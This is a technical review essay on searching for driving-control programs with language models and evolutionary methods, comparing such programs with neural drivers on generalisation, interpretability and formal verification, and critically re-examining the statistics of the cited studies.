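ADRD revises one program at a time, while evolutionary code search keeps a population of programs, scores each in simulation, and has a language model alter or combine the best. Older evolutionary methods changed code at random, which usually broke it, but a language model can make purposeful changes, such as making the car brake earlier. *FunSearch* (2023) made the technique well known by applying it to mathematical problems. *EvoSignal* (2026), its closest counterpart in road traffic, applies the technique to programs that control traffic lights.

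Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code Evolution for Control*, used it to search for control programs. Their only task was Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land on a pad, so their results aren't direct evidence about driving, but they show how much the feedback matters. With about 45 calls to GPT-4o, showing the model a series of programs ordered from worse to better produced an average reward of 9.1, and prompting it for five specific kinds of edit produced 6.2. A third method, which added episode statistics, descriptions of failures and hints about the game, reached 66.6. Some of that gain may come from the human knowledge in the hints rather than from the search.

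The third method used about 200 calls to find a 59-line program that any programmer can follow. The program fires the main engine when the craft is falling faster than a limit, which drops from 1.0 to 0.5 to 0.2 as the craft nears the ground. It succeeded, meaning it earned a reward of at least 200, in 70 per cent of episodes, compared with 60 per cent for a PPO network trained for a million steps. Guo and colleagues conclude that the program is more reliable "in safety-critical metrics".

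The average rewards point the other way, at 143.6 for the program and 214 for the network. If 70 per cent of the program's episodes earned at least 200, the rest averaged at most

$$\frac{143.6 - 0.7 \times 200}{0.3} = 12$$

For the network's failures to have been as bad as the program's, its successes would need to have averaged about 349, more than a good landing normally earns. Many of the network's failures were therefore probably landings that scored a little under 200, while the program's were probably crashes. A car that drives well slightly more often but fails much worse would not be safer. The gap between 70 and 60 per cent is also a single landing if both rates come from ten episodes, the number used to score candidates during the search.

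### Leaving the numbers to an optimiser

In both methods, the language model chooses the thresholds as well as the structure. In *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025) object that these models write sensible structures but choose numbers badly. A good program with one poor constant then scores low, and the search may discard it.

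Their remedy is to separate the program's structure from its numbers again. Software replaces every number in a candidate program with an adjustable parameter. A simple optimiser then changes the parameters at random for 100 rounds, keeping changes that raise the reward. The language model receives the improved programs and proposes new structures. With the same computing time, this raised the reward on all five simulated tasks, for example from 533 to 591 for swinging up a pendulum and from 33.8 to 152.5 for making a four-legged robot walk backwards. None of the tasks was driving, but driving programs contain the same kind of numerical thresholds.

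The programs that Bosio and colleagues print are all under 35 lines, but they are harder to read than their length suggests. One controls a cup that has to catch a ball on a string. It moves the cup sideways only if the absolute distance between cup and ball is greater than −12.071. This looks like a safety check, but it has no effect because the condition is always true, probably because the optimiser moved the threshold below zero. Another program, for a walking robot, adds random noise to every action, so it can respond differently to identical readings.

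The variable names in the cup program are a more serious problem. The task is two-dimensional, and the program receives eight numbers. It labels the first three `ball_pos` and the other five `cup_pos`, although a ball in two dimensions has only two position coordinates. The language model invented these names, and they cannot be right, so an auditor who trusted them would misunderstand the program. The program still earns a good reward because the search scores only its behavior.

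### Free Python or a restricted language

A fixed language prevents this mistake. For example, the designers of Verma and colleagues' racing language set the meaning of `TrackPos`, and the search cannot rename it.

In return, unrestricted Python can express much more. A Coder could write out the RSS safe-distance formula, with its squared speeds, which the racing template can only approximate. Its program could also store earlier actions or loop over any number of vehicles. The program still cannot use information the car does not receive, such as which parked vans block the view.

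If driving programs are written in a restricted language, a designer can show once that none of them can command more than a certain speed. If they are written in unrestricted Python, someone has to check each new program, and no general method can decide even whether an arbitrary program will finish running. ADRD's Coder may well produce a short tree of comparisons, which a verification tool can still handle easily, but only its prompt keeps it to that form. Guo and colleagues run their programs in a sandbox that blocks many of Python's built-in functions, which protects the computer but would not stop a program from issuing a dangerous driving command.

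Language models have seen far more Python than any specialised driving language, so they tend to make up operations when writing in the latter. *PolicyEvolve* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a compromise called LLM-GS, in which the model writes Python and the system then converts it into a restricted language.

*REINS* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead restricts the form of the rules. Each rule consists of conditions and a recommended action, and must fit one of seven templates. Each condition compares one named quantity, such as the time to collision, with a threshold. The language model proposes the rule, and driving data usually set the threshold, for example at a chosen percentile. The car starts with 88 rules. When no stored rule fits the scene well enough, the system queries the language model, checks the proposed rule against a prediction of the next few moments, and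 stores it if it passes.

Over 1,000 simulated motorway drives, the model made about 39,000 proposals. The format check rejected 2.1 per cent of them and the prediction rejected 18 per cent. Almost all the others were duplicates, which left 57 new rules. An audit found 54 of these consistent with driving guidelines and three too specific. The templates make such an audit feasible because software can recognise duplicates and a person can review 57 rules of a known form, whereas 40,000 free-form Python functions would be much harder to check.

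The new rules also reduced collisions. With them, 5.67 per cent of the 20-second drives included a collision, compared with 9.63 per cent with only the original 88 rules and 12.83 per cent for the best rival method. That is still roughly one collision every six minutes in deliberately difficult traffic, and Cui and colleagues accept that it is not good enough for deployment.

As the paper defines the check on new rules, a rule passes only if its conditions remain true at every predicted step. This makes sense for "if the time to collision is above four seconds, speed up". But "if the time to collision is below two seconds, slow down" would fail whenever slowing down worked, because the time to collision would then rise above two seconds. Someone who had read all 145 stored rules also could not tell which action the system would choose when rules conflicted, because one trained network scores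 each rule's relevance to the scene and others predict the results of each action.

### Writing only the schedule

Another way to limit a language model is to let it decide the order of manoeuvres and leave the driving to existing software. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Instruction Realization with LLM-Enabled Multi-Planner Scheduling in Autonomous Vehicles*, do this for passengers' requests. When a passenger remarks "I feel unsafe", a single call to the model produces a script that switches between five motion planners, for keeping the lane, changing left, changing right, accelerating and decelerating. Each planner repeatedly calculates the best path over a short horizon from a model of the vehicle. Much simplified, a script to move right might be:

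```
decelerate          until  gap in the right lane > 20 m
change lane right   until  the car is in the right lane
keep lane
```

The script monitors the traffic and switches planners when a condition holds, so the car does not have to wait for the language model again. Liu and colleagues tested this approach in nuPlan with the DeepSeek-V3 model, on a benchmark of 1,050 pairs of instructions and traffic scenes. The scripts carried out 84 per cent of the instructions, and 99 per cent of the scenes ended without a collision. A version of DiLu that chose among planners once a second scored 51 and 92 per cent on the same two measures.

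The paper argues that the script is easy to trace, and that a flawed script cannot endanger anyone because every action comes from a planner with its own safety constraints. The first claim is reasonable, but the paper's results contradict the second. When the acceleration planner ran alone, only 57 per cent of scenes ended without a collision. Much of the safety therefore depends on switching planners at the right moment, and the language model writes the conditions for switching.

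A restricted language for schedules would suit this problem well, since it would need little beyond the planners, the switching conditions and their order. A checker could then reject any schedule that accelerates the car without monitoring the gap ahead. It could also require a time limit for each stage, because without one, the car in the example above keeps decelerating until it stops in traffic if no gap opens in the right lane. The published system generates general executable code, so a checker would first have to identify the stages.

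### Coding agents and a frozen driver

By late 2026, language models were revising much larger pieces of driving software. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds code around end-to-end driving networks whose weights stay fixed. Some of the code implements skills, such as timing a merge or passing an obstacle, and some decides whether a skill or the network controls the speed and steering. Coding agents based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models examine records of simulated drives in CARLA, rewrite both kinds of code, and run the system again. The code inside a skill can take any form, but the skill must declare when it applies, which controls it needs, when it has finished and when the network can take over again.

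The added code raised the share of Bench2Drive routes that the network AutoMoT completed successfully from 75 to 93 per cent. The agents had developed the code on some of these routes, including ones chosen because the network did badly on them. On the routes kept out of development, the code raised the score only from 97.6 to 97.9 out of 100. Longest6, a set of 36 routes that played no part in the revisions, gives better evidence that the improvements carry over to new routes. AutoMoT scored 25 on it alone, and 36, 44 and then 52 after three successive rounds of revision. The code developed on AutoMoT also raised the score of a second network, SimLingo, from 22 to 47.

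Huang and colleagues also tested the written code without the network. On 62 Bench2Drive routes, many of them difficult, the network alone completed 39 and the full system 60. When they replaced the network with a rule-based planner and kept the same skills, the system completed only 27. In one merge they describe, a skill sets the speed while the network steers, so an auditor could read the code that controls the speed but not how the network decides to steer.

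## How well searched programs drive and generalise

Two groups compared a searched program with a neural driver trained for the same task. Sun and colleagues used simulated traffic in CARLA, and Verma and colleagues used the race tracks of TORCS. Both groups concluded that their programs generalise, meaning that they also drive well in conditions absent from training. The CARLA evidence comes from 50 trials per condition, and other researchers have since disputed the explanation for the racing results.

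### Fifty trials per condition

Sun and colleagues used four scenarios: following a car, merging at a crossroads, merging at a roundabout and turning left at a crossroads. Human drivers supplied the demonstrations. One baseline was a set of rules based on RSS, which responds to vehicles ahead and alongside and has hand-tuned coefficients. The other was GAIL in its original form, with a neural network in place of the program. They trained the network and the program for 500 iterations each.

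In the first experiment, the search produced a separate program for each scenario. The researchers measured collisions, time taken, acceleration and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes, a common measure of discomfort), and published the results as bar charts. They reported that the programs had lower acceleration and jerk than the network. In some scenarios the programs also accelerated less than the human demonstrators, which they attribute to human error.

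These comparisons do not isolate the effect of using a program. Sun and colleagues attribute the network's unstable driving to its lack of prior knowledge, such as waypoints, to constrain its output. A network that chose only a speed and a waypoint, as the program does, might have driven just as smoothly, but the paper reports no such test. The program also differs from the rules in both structure and coefficients, so comparing them does not separate the two effects. The searched coefficients make the car drop back earlier, which alone could reduce hard braking. Putting these coefficients into the old rules would have tested this.

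For the second experiment, the researchers trained one program on three scenarios together. They ran it 50 times in each of them and 50 times in the left turn, which it had not seen. The paper gives percentages, from which the counts and 95 per cent confidence intervals (by Wilson's method) follow:

| Scenario | Collisions in 50 trials | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | 2 | 4% | 1–13% |
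| Crossroads merge | 6 | 12% | 6–24% |
| Roundabout merge | 5 | 10% | 4–21% |
| Crossroads left turn (unseen) | 10 | 20% | 11–33% |

A true collision rate anywhere from roughly 1 to 13 per cent could plausibly have produced two collisions in 50 trials. The intervals overlap too much to reliably rank the two merges from the table, or even the crossroads merge and the left turn.

The left turn had the most collisions, but this may be because crossing oncoming traffic is harder than following a car, even for a program trained to do it. The first experiment included a program trained on left turns, which would help to separate the difficulty of the turn from the effect of training. However, its collision rate appears only as a bar in a chart, and the text describes the overall change from separate programs to a shared one as "a slight drop in performance".

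In a further test at the roundabout, a program trained at 21 and 25 km/h was also tested at 35 km/h, a speed not used in training. In 50 trials at each speed, it collided 5, 5 and 6 times respectively. These similar counts are weak evidence of generalisation because the test was too small to detect a serious problem reliably. If the higher speed had doubled the true collision rate from 10 to 20 per cent, comparing 50 trials at each speed would have shown a statistically significant difference less than a third of the time. Distinguishing a true rate of 10 per cent from one of 12 per cent would take about 3,800 trials at each speed.

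It also isn't clear whether these speeds are the car's own or those of the surrounding traffic. They may be the traffic's, because the average merge took 37 seconds at both 21 and 35 km/h, which would be odd if the car itself had driven two thirds faster in the second case.

The paper reports no results for the rules or the network in either unseen condition, so it gives no evidence that the program generalises better than either of them. The rules would have been an especially useful comparison because they were not trained on any scenario, so the distinction between seen and unseen scenarios does not apply to them.

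The samples support a less favourable conclusion about safety than Sun and colleagues draw when they write that their program "can drive safely and smoothly". Even at the lowest rate in the interval for roundabout merges, about 4 per cent, the program would collide in roughly one merge in 25. Fifty trials could not have shown that the program was safe, because even with no collisions the interval would have extended to 7 per cent.

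These intervals also account only for chance variation between individual trials. Running the search again might return a different program with a different collision rate, and the paper doesn't report how much the results vary between searches. When researchers later repeated the training 25 times for racing, the results varied widely.

### Slower laps and fewer crashes

Verma and colleagues trained one neural driver and one program on each of two tracks, then raced them on two further tracks of comparable difficulty. Lap times are averages over a three-lap race:

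| Trained on | Raced on | Program | Neural driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | CG-Speedway-1 | 1:01.56 | 0:54.27 |
| CG-Speedway-1 | CG Track 2 | 1:40.57 | Crashed after 1,608 m |
| CG-Speedway-1 | E-Road | 1:51.59 | Crashed after 1,902 m |
| Aalborg | Aalborg | 2:38.87 | 1:49.66 |
| Aalborg | Alpine 2 | 3:16.68 | Crashed after 1,688 m |
| Aalborg | Ruudskogen | 3:19.77 | Crashed after 3,232 m |

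The program's laps took 13 per cent longer than the neural driver's on the easier training track and 45 per cent longer on Aalborg. But the program finished all four new tracks, while the neural driver finished none.

The program also steered more gently. On the easier track, the standard deviation of its steering commands was 0.13, compared with 0.60 for the network. The researchers also tested both with the sensors for engine speed and track position failing half the time. On Aalborg, the program then drove 1,477 metres before crashing, a little over half a lap, while the network drove 71 metres. The researchers chose those two sensors because the program depends on them, so the test did not favour it.

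Verma and colleagues suggest that the template of PID controllers works as a regulariser, a restriction that stops a learner from fitting its training data too closely. A program with only a few constants can't memorise every bend of a track. But the program's lower speed may be a simpler explanation for the results. On Aalborg, where a lap is 2,588 metres, the neural driver averaged 85 km/h and the program averaged 59, as it did on Ruudskogen. The neural driver also nearly completed a lap of Ruudskogen, crashing 42 metres short of the full 3,274.

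In their 2019 PROPEL paper, Verma and colleagues repeated the comparison with 25 training runs on each of five tracks. They tested every driver on the four tracks it had not trained on, which gave 20 combinations of training and test track. PROPEL's programs completed a lap in most runs for 10 of these combinations, compared with 2 for the neural drivers.

Eight of the neural drivers' 18 failures came from networks trained on Ruudskogen or Alpine 2. Most of these networks had also crashed on the track they were trained on, so their failures elsewhere are little evidence about generalisation. Among the 12 combinations with training on the other three tracks, the programs succeeded in five and the networks in two. Where both succeeded, the network was faster. After training on Aalborg, for example, its median lap on the easiest track took 91 seconds, compared with 201 for the program.

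The programs did not generalise reliably. Most PROPEL programs trained on Aalborg crashed on Alpine 2, although the single program from 2018 had finished it. Verma and colleagues accept that generalisation "still leaves much room for improvement".

PROPEL's starting controller, one of the baselines, supports the idea that speed matters. It averaged only 34 to 38 km/h on the five tracks and did not crash. Driving slowly was evidently enough to get round all of them without any learning.

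### A neural driver trained to be cautious

*Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested whether a neural driver would also generalise if it drove more slowly. OOD stands for out of distribution, which means unlike the training conditions. The racing test used the same learning algorithm and the same 29 sensors as the 2018 experiment, but halved one coefficient in the reward so that the network learned to drive more cautiously.

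Of 30 networks trained with this reward on the easier track, 13 learned to complete laps there. Among those 13, 76 per cent also finished the second track in the same series and 69 per cent finished E-Road. Of 15 networks trained on Aalborg, only four learned the track, but all four finished both Alpine 2 and Ruudskogen. With the original reward, the networks crashed on every new track in all three training runs.

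This result shows that a driver doesn't have to be a program to generalise across these tracks. The samples are too small to establish that cautious networks generalise as well as programs. Rajabpour and colleagues count three training runs for the 2018 programs, all of which finished the new tracks. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 44 per cent, and four out of four with a rate as low as 51 per cent. The 69 per cent rate on E-Road (nine of 13 networks) has an interval from 42 to 87 per cent.

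The large share of networks that never learned the training track is a weakness, but perhaps not a serious one, because a developer can identify and discard them before testing elsewhere, although this uses extra computing time. The caution may have made learning harder. In the PROPEL experiments, the same algorithm with the usual reward learned Aalborg in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 27 per cent here, but other differences between the two set-ups could also explain the gap.

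Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that NDPS and PROPEL produced cautious programs that generalised because their searches failed to find fast ones for the training track, and that better searches would end this generalisation. If the template prevents a program from racing at the limit of the training track, this conjecture is close to the original explanation, because the program form did help by making the car slow. The two groups would then disagree mainly about whether a developer needs a restricted language to get that effect. The cautious reward shows that the language is unnecessary, and a reward is easier to adjust if the car is too slow.

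The PROPEL paper offers mixed evidence on the conjecture. PROPEL can also produce decision trees, which were about as fast as the neural drivers on one of the two easiest tracks and faster on the other, with median laps of 78.3 and 79.4 seconds against 78.8 and 89.7. If speed were the whole explanation, the trees should have generalised about as badly as the networks. Verma and colleagues report that the trees generalised better than the networks but worse than the slower programs built from PID controllers. The trees' disadvantage against the slower programs fits the conjecture, but their advantage over the networks does not, although the networks' failures on their own training tracks make them look worse in the comparison.

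### Fewer inputs

The racing program printed for Aalborg reads two of the 29 sensors, whereas a network normally uses all of them. With more inputs, a learner can learn more coincidences that hold only on the training track. According to Rajabpour and colleagues, using fewer inputs explains part of the advantage that researchers had credited to programs.

Rajabpour and colleagues draw their evidence from Karel, a grid world in which a simulated robot climbs stairs, escapes from mazes and collects markers. Earlier researchers had found that programs trained on small grids also worked on 100 by 100 grids, while networks that received the entire grid did not. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network only the cells around the robot and the robot's last action. The last action matters because the view from a stair can be identical on the way up and on the way down.

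After training on grids of at most 12 by 12 cells, this network solved four of the five tasks perfectly on the large grid. The restricted view helps because it favours methods that work on a grid of any size, such as following the right-hand wall of a maze. It was not enough for the fifth task, harvesting markers, where the average return fell from 0.59 on the small grid to 0.04 on the large one.

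The cautious networks in the racing test kept all 29 sensors, so the experiment supports the explanation based on speed. The effect of sparse inputs on driving is still extrapolated from grid worlds. Giving a network only the two sensors in the Aalborg acceleration program, or the few that the steering program needs, would test that effect directly.

### Leaving a tighter parking space

The parking task is the best evidence that the form of a program can matter. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines with the method of Inala and colleagues and 15 neural networks. Each driver then faced 100 spaces like those in training and 100 tighter ones:

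| | State machines | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average success, training spaces | 26% | 86% |
| Average success, tighter spaces | 16% | 18% |
| Drivers that solved all 100 training spaces | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Drivers that solved all 100 tighter spaces | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |

The state machines and the networks have almost the same average success rate in the tighter spaces. The networks' success rate fell much further when the spaces shrank, but it was higher to begin with. A state machine that fails 74 per cent of the time in training and 84 per cent of the time in tighter spaces has not generalised in any useful sense.

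Two of the 30 state machines drove perfectly and none of the 15 networks did, but this difference could be due to chance. If each network also had a 2-in-30 chance of driving perfectly, all 15 would fail to do so about one time in three.

A developer would discard any driver that hadn't mastered the training spaces, so the more useful comparison is among the eight that had, two state machines and six networks. Both state machines also mastered the tighter spaces, and none of the networks did. If the form of the driver made no difference, the chance that the two successes would both be state machines would be one in 28. This is some evidence that state machines generalise better, though it depends on only two programs. It also fits the task, because a loop that reverses until the rear gap is small needs no change when the space gets shorter.

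The 2026 version of *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* explains all these results by two conditions. The chosen form must be able to represent a driver that generalises (expressivity), and training must be able to find that driver (discoverability). On the race tracks, networks could always represent a careful driver, but the original reward led training towards a fast one. In parking, a network with memory could in principle represent the loop, but Rajabpour and colleagues found no neural driver that generalised reliably.

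If this account is right, programs will have a lasting advantage where the solution needs something that networks struggle to learn. One proposed example is a maze with wide corridors, where following a wall no longer works and the robot has to remember where it has been. FunSearch, an evolutionary code search, found a standard algorithm that solves such mazes at any size. A network with memory reached the goal about a tenth of the time, even on mazes of the size it had trained on.

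However, the program could read the full map and the goal's position, whereas the task as Rajabpour and colleagues describe it lets the robot sense only the neighbouring cells. The program therefore appears to have had better inputs than the driver it was compared with, which may be the same flaw that they criticise in earlier work. Everyday driving also seldom involves searching a maze, so it is uncertain how many driving tasks would benefit from the program's advantage.

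Neither Verma and colleagues nor Inala and colleagues appear to have published a reply. The re-examination's main conclusion is that neural drivers "can match or exceed" programs on these benchmarks. This is well supported for racing, but for parking the support depends on whether one counts average success or complete reliability.

### What the driving results establish

Program search can find short programs that complete laps, merge into traffic and leave parking spaces in simulation. On training tracks, racing programs built from PID controllers were slower than neural drivers that had learned the track, in one case by almost half. None of the experiments showed a collision rate acceptable on a road.

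These results also do not show whether a program drives more safely than a network with the same inputs, choice of outputs and typical speed. The program and the network probably had different outputs to choose from in CARLA, and they drove at different speeds in TORCS. ADRD's longer drives in motorway traffic do not answer the question either, because its neural baseline had so little training. A fair test would match all three factors and repeat the training dozens of times for both the program and the network. It would also need thousands of trials per condition to detect small differences in collision rates.

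Until someone runs such a test, a developer has little reason to choose a searched program for its driving alone. Rajabpour and colleagues still expect the racing and parking programs to be easier to interpret and verify than their networks, but their experiments did not test this.

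## Reading the program and proving things about it

If a program found by search does not clearly drive better than a network, the main reason to choose the program is that an auditor can read it and prove things about it. Many researchers treat programs as readable by definition. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which reviews more than 250 papers, calls a learned policy inherently understandable when it is "interpretable by its form", for example because it consists of rules, a decision tree or a program. This definition does not require anyone to check whether a reader understands the policy.

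A stricter standard is that someone with the printed program and a description of the scene should be able to predict what the car will do next.

### Two programs that read alike

Verma and colleagues printed the acceleration programs that NDPS found for both of its training tracks. The two programs contain the same operations in the same order and differ only in their constants:

| | Aalborg | CG-Speedway-1 |
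|---|---|---|
| Counts as centred within | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Target engine speed, centred / otherwise | 0.44 / 0.40 | 0.64 / 0.60 |
| Proportional coefficient | 3.97 | 0.95 |
| Integral coefficient | 0.01 | 5.02 |
| Derivative coefficient | 48.79 | 43.89 |

The summary "hold the engine near a target speed, slightly higher on the centre line" fits both the Aalborg and CG-Speedway-1 programs, but they can return commands of opposite sign when the engine is equally far below their targets. In the earlier example, the engine speed rose by 0.01 at each reading to 0.04 below the Aalborg program's target, and the program eased off with a command of −0.33. When the engine speed rises in the same way to 0.04 below the CG-Speedway-1 program's target, that program returns +1.11. Its integral coefficient is about 500 times as large as the Aalborg program's, so the errors of the last five readings add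 1.51 to the result.

A reader with a calculator can work out both programs' answers in a minute, and no one can come close to that with the neural teacher. But a reader who predicts one program's answer from how the other behaves will get it wrong.

The twelve-cell programs of Sun and colleagues are also hard to read because each cell works on the output of the one before it. To know what the ninth operation does, a reader must first work out the results of the first eight. A name such as `Intersect` identifies the operation but not its two inputs. The highway rules that Sharifi and Fallah's method found are easier to read because each rule can be checked on its own.

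The right-turn listing is a poor guide to how hard a full program would be to read. Sun and colleagues present it as pseudo-code for an example program, and its two logical lines do not show what the twelve cells contain. To predict the car's behaviour, an auditor would need all twelve selected operations in order, their definitions and every fitted number.

Familiar names can also make a condition look simpler than it is. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, searched for programs that assign jobs to machines in a factory. Their conditions use five named quantities, such as the share of machines that are free, but each condition adds up all five with separate weights. One of them, with the names written out, is:

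```
1.00 + 0.79*load_balance - 0.84*free_machines + 1.20*free_operations
     - 0.84*job_balance - 1.84*shortest_operation_balance > 0
```

A reader can tell from the signs that more free machines make this condition less likely to hold, but whether it holds on a given morning depends on all six numbers. Hu, Zhang and Baier acknowledge that large programs are hard for people to understand, and they limit theirs to a depth of four. If depth counts the conditions along one route, a program can still have up to 15 conditions and 90 numbers. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the best available program gets closer to the ideal one as the depth limit rises. A developer who wants better performance therefore has a reason to accept a program that is harder to read.

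### Deeper trees in denser traffic

ADRD's decision trees show the same pressure in driving. Zeng and colleagues asked the language model for an aggressive driving style on a four-lane motorway and measured the resulting program at three traffic densities:

| Traffic density | Nodes | Branches | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 49 | 56 | 10 |
| 1.00 | 61 | 60 | 12 |
| 1.25 | 65 | 68 | 34 |

The number of nodes grew by a third, while the depth more than tripled. Depth matters more to a reader because it is the number of conditions they must keep in mind on the longest path to a decision.

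The branch counts suggest that the programs contain 28, 30 and 34 tests, if a branch is a connection between two nodes and every test has two outcomes. The program for the densest traffic would then have as many tests as its depth, so its longest route would pass through every test. Code of this shape is usually a long run of "else if" lines, in which the last line applies only when all the earlier conditions have failed. A strict tree with 65 nodes would have 64 connections, not 68, so some routes probably merge. If they do, knowing which line the program reached is not always enough to determine the route it took.

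Zeng and colleagues conclude that harder traffic forces the model to make finer distinctions. That is plausible, but they report only one program per density, and the jump from 12 to 34 could partly reflect how the model happened to lay out its code. They also chose low densities so that the programs would remain largely free of collisions during training, whereas their main driving tests used densities from 2.0 to 3.0.

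The complexity of the tree also depended on driving style. At a density of 2.0, a request for conservative driving produced a shallow, simple tree, while a request for aggressive driving produced a deeper, more complex one. Zeng and colleagues describe their trees as easy for experts to read and check for faults, but they did not test this on readers. The tree they print as an example omits some numerical values.

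### Measuring whether anyone understands

Verma and colleagues wrote in 2018 that interpretability "cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments". The obvious experiment is expensive because it needs participants who can program.

*Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023) proposes a measure that takes fewer resources, the LINT score. One language model describes the program in ordinary language, and a second reconstructs the program from that description alone. The score is the similarity between the original and the reconstruction. The reasoning is that a program is easier to understand if a description in ordinary language preserves its meaning.

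To check the score, the researchers obfuscated programs, rewriting the code to do the same thing but be harder to follow. They assumed that this makes a program less interpretable. The scores were consistent with that assumption, both on ordinary programming problems and on programs that control an agent.

The assumption is reasonable, but it makes for an easy test. A score that can tell a scrambled program from a clean one may not be able to rank two programs that were not scrambled, such as a tree of depth 12 and one of depth 34. Reconstructing a program is also different from predicting what it will do. A description that listed all the constants of the two racing programs would let the second model rebuild both perfectly, but a human reader might still not know which car was about to ease off. In the cup-and-ball program that Bosio and colleagues printed, one model could also pass the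 misleading variable names on to the next without lowering the score.

Hu, Zhang and Baier used a language model more informally, asking ChatGPT-4.1 to explain one of their scheduling programs. They found that it could identify which quantities mattered most in the conditions. Such an explanation helps a reader, but it does not measure whether the reader understands the program correctly.

In a test closer to an auditor's work, researchers would give people the program and a set of scenes and ask them to predict the car's next action. ADRD returns one of five actions, so guessing would be right about 20 per cent of the time. The share of correct predictions at depths 10, 12 and 34 would show how quickly understanding falls with depth. The same people could look for faults that the researchers had planted in the code.

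### Proof by cases

Formal verification can check a program without relying on a person to read it closely. The usual tool is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which takes logical and arithmetic conditions and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. To prove a property of a program, the verifier uses the solver to search for an input that violates it. If the solver proves that there is no such input, the property holds for every input.

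The car in the earlier example, which decelerates 60 metres behind a slower one, is simple enough to do by hand. With d as the RSS safe distance, again assumed to be the distance that the coefficients multiply, the searched thresholds amount to:

```
if gap < 1.87 * d:       phase = decelerate
else if gap < 2.16 * d:  phase = follow
else:                    phase = catch up
```

A sensible property to prove is that the car decelerates whenever the gap is shorter than the safe distance d. A counterexample would need a gap below d in one of the other two phases. This is impossible because the gap is at least 1.87d in the follow phase and at least 2.16d in the catch-up phase, and d is never negative. The proof does not depend on the formula for d, so the property holds at every speed and for every choice of response time and braking.

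The formula is necessary for a question about particular distances. For a car at 15 m/s with the earlier values for response time and braking, the safe distance behind a car travelling at v metres per second is 39.75 − v²/16. Multiplying by 1.87 gives the gaps at which the program must decelerate:

| Speed of the car ahead | Decelerates below |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 74.3 m |
| 5 m/s | 71.4 m |
| 10 m/s | 62.6 m |
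| 12 m/s | 57.5 m |
| 15 m/s | 48.0 m |

If an auditor asked whether the car always decelerates when it is 60 metres behind another vehicle, a solver would return a counterexample, such as a vehicle ahead travelling at 12 m/s, which puts the program in the follow phase. The solver could also prove the corrected statement, that the car decelerates at 60 metres behind any vehicle travelling at up to 11 m/s. Simulated drives could not establish this, however many were run, because they would test only some of the speeds in that range.

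Decision trees are especially easy to check this way. Every path through a tree is a list of comparisons that ends in an action, so a verifier can examine the paths one at a time. VIPER, which Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published in 2018, was an early attempt to use this structure. Like NDPS, it imitates a neural teacher, but it produces a decision tree.

Verma and colleagues included VIPER among the baselines for PROPEL. VIPER's trees were faster than the NDPS programs, with median laps of 84, 88 and 111 seconds on the three easiest tracks, compared with 108, 127 and 163. Like the NDPS programs, the trees crashed exactly as often as the neural teachers they imitated. Evidently, using a form that is easy to verify does not make the car safe. Someone still has to choose a property worth proving and reject the trees that fail it.

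### The smoothness proofs

Verma and colleagues proved that the acceleration command from the program PROPEL found changes by less than 0.63 from one step to the next if the sizes of the last six changes in engine speed add up to less than 0.003. The solver Z3 took 0.49 seconds to prove this.

The program has two branches, with target engine speeds of 0.45 near the centre line and 0.39 elsewhere, and both use coefficients of 3.54, 0.03 and 53.39. If the integral term covers five readings, as in the NDPS programs, the proof needs only two cases:

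```
same branch at both steps:  (3.54 + 0.03 + 53.39) * 0.003  = 0.17
switch of branch adds:      (3.54 + 5 * 0.03) * 0.06       = 0.22
largest possible change:                                     0.39
```

The first line covers the worst case within a branch, in which the whole change in engine speed comes at the latest reading. The second adds the effect of moving the target by 0.06. The total is below 0.63, so the published property is correct but somewhat looser than it needs to be.

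The guarantee is weak, though. TORCS normally takes accelerator commands between 0 and 1, so a change of 0.63 is nearly two thirds of the pedal's travel. The guarantee also applies only when the engine speed is almost constant. If engine speed rises by 0.01 per reading, it changes by 0.06 over six readings, which is twenty times the permitted total.

The 2018 paper contains similar results for the NDPS programs. For the Aalborg acceleration program, the limits are 0.006 for the engine speed and 0.49 for the command, and the same calculation by hand gives 0.48. Verma and colleagues also proved that the steering command stays below 101.08 in magnitude. That figure comes from a case in which the car's position jumps from one end of the permitted range to the other between two readings. No car can move sideways that fast, but the solver had no model of how cars move. Verma and colleagues note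 that these bounds are not very useful in TORCS, because the simulator cuts off extreme commands.

One of the 2018 properties does not hold for the steering programs printed in the paper. According to the property, if the last six changes in track position add up to less than 0.006, the steering command changes by less than 0.11. But the printed Aalborg program multiplies the latest change in position by 49.98, so if a car has been exactly on the centre line and then drifts by 0.005, the command changes by about 0.26. The other printed steering program also exceeds the limit. Either the solver received a different program or property, or the published figure is wrong. An auditor should therefore rerun any proof on the code in the car rather than rely on the developer's statement that it succeeded.

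### From a smooth pedal to no collisions

A car that never moves its accelerator satisfies the smoothness property perfectly and leaves the road at the first bend. The property concerns the program's output, whereas a collision depends on what the output does to the car and on what everyone else does. To state "does not collide" as mathematics, a verifier needs a model of both:

$$x_{t+1} = F\big(x_t,\, P(x_t),\, w_t\big), \qquad \text{gap}(x_t) > 0 \;\text{ for every } t$$

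Here x_t is the state of the road at step t, P is the program, w_t is what the other road users do, and F is the model that computes the next state from these three. The second statement has to hold for every starting state and every behaviour of the other road users that the developer considers possible.

Checking this by following the car step by step soon becomes unmanageable. On the assumptions above, ADRD's deepest program can return an action at 31 places. Over ten decisions, or ten seconds of driving, that allows about 820 trillion sequences of returns, though many could never occur on a road.

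Verifiers usually look for an invariant, a set of safe states that the car never leaves, instead of following every sequence of states. They have to prove that the car starts inside the set, that no state in the set is a collision, and that one time step from any state in the set leads to another state in the set. The last condition applies at every step, so the proof covers journeys of any length.

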